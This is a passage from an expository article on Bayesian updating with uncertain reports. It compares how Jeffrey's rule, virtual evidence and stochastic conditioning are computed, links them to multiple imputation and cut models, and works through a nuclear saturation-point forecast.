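Sidajaya and colleagues contrast this with conditioning on the results one at a time, which treats them all as coming from the same x. If that process converges, it ends in certainty about one value. For example, if 80% of an endless series of strips from one patient were positive, conditioning on each result would make disease certain, whereas the repeated Jeffrey update would stop at 0.8.

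### Computing the forecasts

The formulas above are easy to use for models A and B because each ordinary posterior has a simple form. In most scientific models it doesn't, so a computer has to approximate the posterior by sampling. Under Jeffrey's rule, the joint density of x and y is p(x) p(y|x) q(y) / p(y). The division by p(y) is difficult to include because p(y) is an integral over x with a different value for every y. Leaving it out is an obvious shortcut, but the samples then follow the virtual-evidence posterior with q in place of λ. In model B, this would give x a mean of 1.478 instead of 1.917.

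The safe method is to draw a value of y from q, find the posterior p(x|y) as if that value were exact, draw x from it, and repeat. Drawing y′ from p(y′|x) each time also gives the forecast, but every draw of y requires a separate calculation. According to Munk and colleagues, if one run of approximate inference takes c units of computation and a good average needs n draws of y, virtual evidence takes c units and Jeffrey's rule takes c × n. Stochastic conditioning takes c units if its score has a formula, or c × n if the computer has to estimate the score by sampling.

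When time is short, Munk and colleagues suggest starting with a quick method and then checking the result with the appropriate one. This is reasonable if the report is precise, but in model B the quick method's answer would be badly wrong. They also recommend amortised inference, in which the computer learns in advance a function that turns any y into an approximate posterior. Each of the n posteriors then takes very little computation. If y has only a few values, as in model A, computing one posterior for each value is enough.

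Estimating an average that contains another average can take far more samples than estimating an ordinary one. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) studies estimates that use N outer draws and M inner draws for each outer draw. In general, their mean squared error shrinks only as 1/N + 1/M. With the best split between inner and outer draws, cutting this error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many total draws, compared with ten times for an ordinary average. The error shrinks somewhat faster for smoother functions.

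Jeffrey's rule avoids this penalty because it takes a plain average of the posteriors. Rainforth and colleagues point out that when the outer calculation is linear in the inner average, the two loops can be merged into one, so a single draw of x for each y is enough. A sampling program may still need a long run to produce each reliable draw, so this reduces the number of samples to keep but doesn't remove the computational burden that Munk and colleagues describe.

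Stochastic conditioning isn't linear, because its score is the exponential of an average. Suppose that a program estimates the score by drawing M new values of y for each x, averaging the log likelihoods and taking the exponential. The estimate is too high on average, and its expected value is the power mean from the earlier section with α = 1/M. In model B, this is equivalent to adding 1/M to the instrument's error variance. Sampling methods that rely on unbiased likelihood estimates would therefore converge to the wrong posterior:

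| Draws of y per estimate | Mean of x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.478 |
| 10 | 1.840 |
| 100 | 1.909 |
| Exact score | 1.917 |

With one draw, a program meant for stochastic conditioning produces the virtual-evidence answer.

Sampling is sometimes unnecessary for virtual evidence. Ruiz, López-de-Teruel and Garrido (1998), in *Probabilistic Inference from Arbitrary Uncertainty using Mixtures of Factorized Generalized Gaussians*, approximate both the prior and the likelihood by mixtures of normal distributions. The posterior is then also a mixture, with one component for each pair of prior and likelihood components, and simple formulas give its weights, means and variances. This method suits evidence such as the smudged digit, whose likelihood has two peaks.

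### Filling in missing data

Statisticians have long used the safe method for missing data, where it is called multiple imputation. They fill in the missing values several times with random draws, analyse each completed data set as if it were real, and combine the results. *Multiple imputation*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, also advises fitting the model to each completed data set separately and then combining the posterior draws. If y is the missing data and q is the distribution used to fill it in, the combined posterior is the one Jeffrey's rule gives.

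*Multiple Imputation* (2018) warns that the method doesn't generally give valid Bayesian inference. It does if whoever fills in the data draws the missing values from the same distribution the analyst's model would give for them. This is another form of the requirement that q be the reasoner's whole opinion about y. One set of imputations therefore can't serve two analysts whose models predict different missing values, just as one reported distribution can't be the final opinion of two doctors with different priors.

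The usual formula for combining the results also resembles the variance split for forecasts. As *A Copula-based Imputation Model for Missing Data of Mixed Type* (2017) describes, the total variance from M completed data sets is

T = W + (1 + 1/M) B

where W is the average variance within the analyses and B is the variance between their estimates. The extra B/M allows for having only a limited number of draws. In model B, W is 0.083 and B is about 0.842, so ten draws give a total of about 1.01 for x, compared with 0.924 for unlimited draws.

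"Cut" models use the same calculation for a different reason. In these models, one part estimates a quantity φ from data z, and another part uses φ and further data w to estimate η. In a full Bayesian analysis, the posterior for φ would also depend on w. According to *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025), an analyst may want to prevent this if the second part of the model is unreliable or the full calculation is too demanding. The analyst then draws φ from p(φ|z) and η from p(η|w, φ), so uncertainty about φ still affects η but w has no effect on φ. This is Jeffrey's rule with φ as y, η as x and p(φ|z) as the report.

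*Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes computation for these models as challenging. In an attempt to speed it up, the program OpenBUGS has a "cut" function that is meant to block the feedback within a single sampling run. But Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, showed that this algorithm doesn't converge to a well-defined distribution. He used multiple imputation as the gold standard for comparison.

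### A forecast for nuclear matter

Drischler, Giuliani and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian mixture model approach to quantifying the empirical nuclear saturation point*, applied the method to a quantity that nobody can measure directly. In an idealised, infinite material made of equal numbers of protons and neutrons, the energy per particle is lowest at a particular density. That density and energy together are called the saturation point. Models fitted to real nuclei predict where it lies, but their predictions disagree by more than their stated uncertainties. In particular, Skyrme models predict higher densities than relativistic mean-field models do.

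Some of the models give a single prediction, some a normal distribution, and others thousands of posterior draws. Drischler and colleagues treated the predicted saturation points (y) as draws from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and covariance (x). They chose a prior that would give a posterior with a simple formula if the predictions were exact.

The calculation repeats a short cycle:

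1. Draw one saturation point from each of eight collections of predictions.
2. Treat the eight points as exact data and calculate the posterior.
3. Draw 100 new saturation points from the resulting predictive distribution.

A million cycles gave 100 million draws. With 95% probability, the density is 0.157 ± 0.010 particles per cubic femtometre and the energy is −15.97 ± 0.40 million electronvolts per particle. A less informative prior gave almost the same intervals, 0.158 ± 0.011 for the density and −15.96 ± 0.43 for the energy.

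The forecast in each cycle is a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The mixture has even heavier tails and is fit well by a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. Most of the width comes from disagreement between the models, and less comes from their own error bars.

Averaging the posteriors gives Jeffrey's rule, while averaging the likelihoods gives virtual evidence. The two generally differ because each posterior has its own normalising term p(y), which changes from one set of draws to the next. Drischler and colleagues say that the two are formally equivalent and that they averaged the posteriors because it takes less computation. The difference is probably small here because the models' own error bars contribute little to the result, but it would grow with wider error bars.

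The intervals also describe a new prediction from another model of the same general kind. They would be narrower for the unknown mean of all such predictions, and neither interval allows for an error that all the models share. Drischler and colleagues nevertheless use the forecast as their estimate of the true saturation point. They then use it as the reported distribution in a second Jeffrey average, together with calculations for pure neutron matter, to estimate how much energy it takes to turn the balanced material into neutrons. They obtain 32.0 ± 1.1 million electronvolts per particle.
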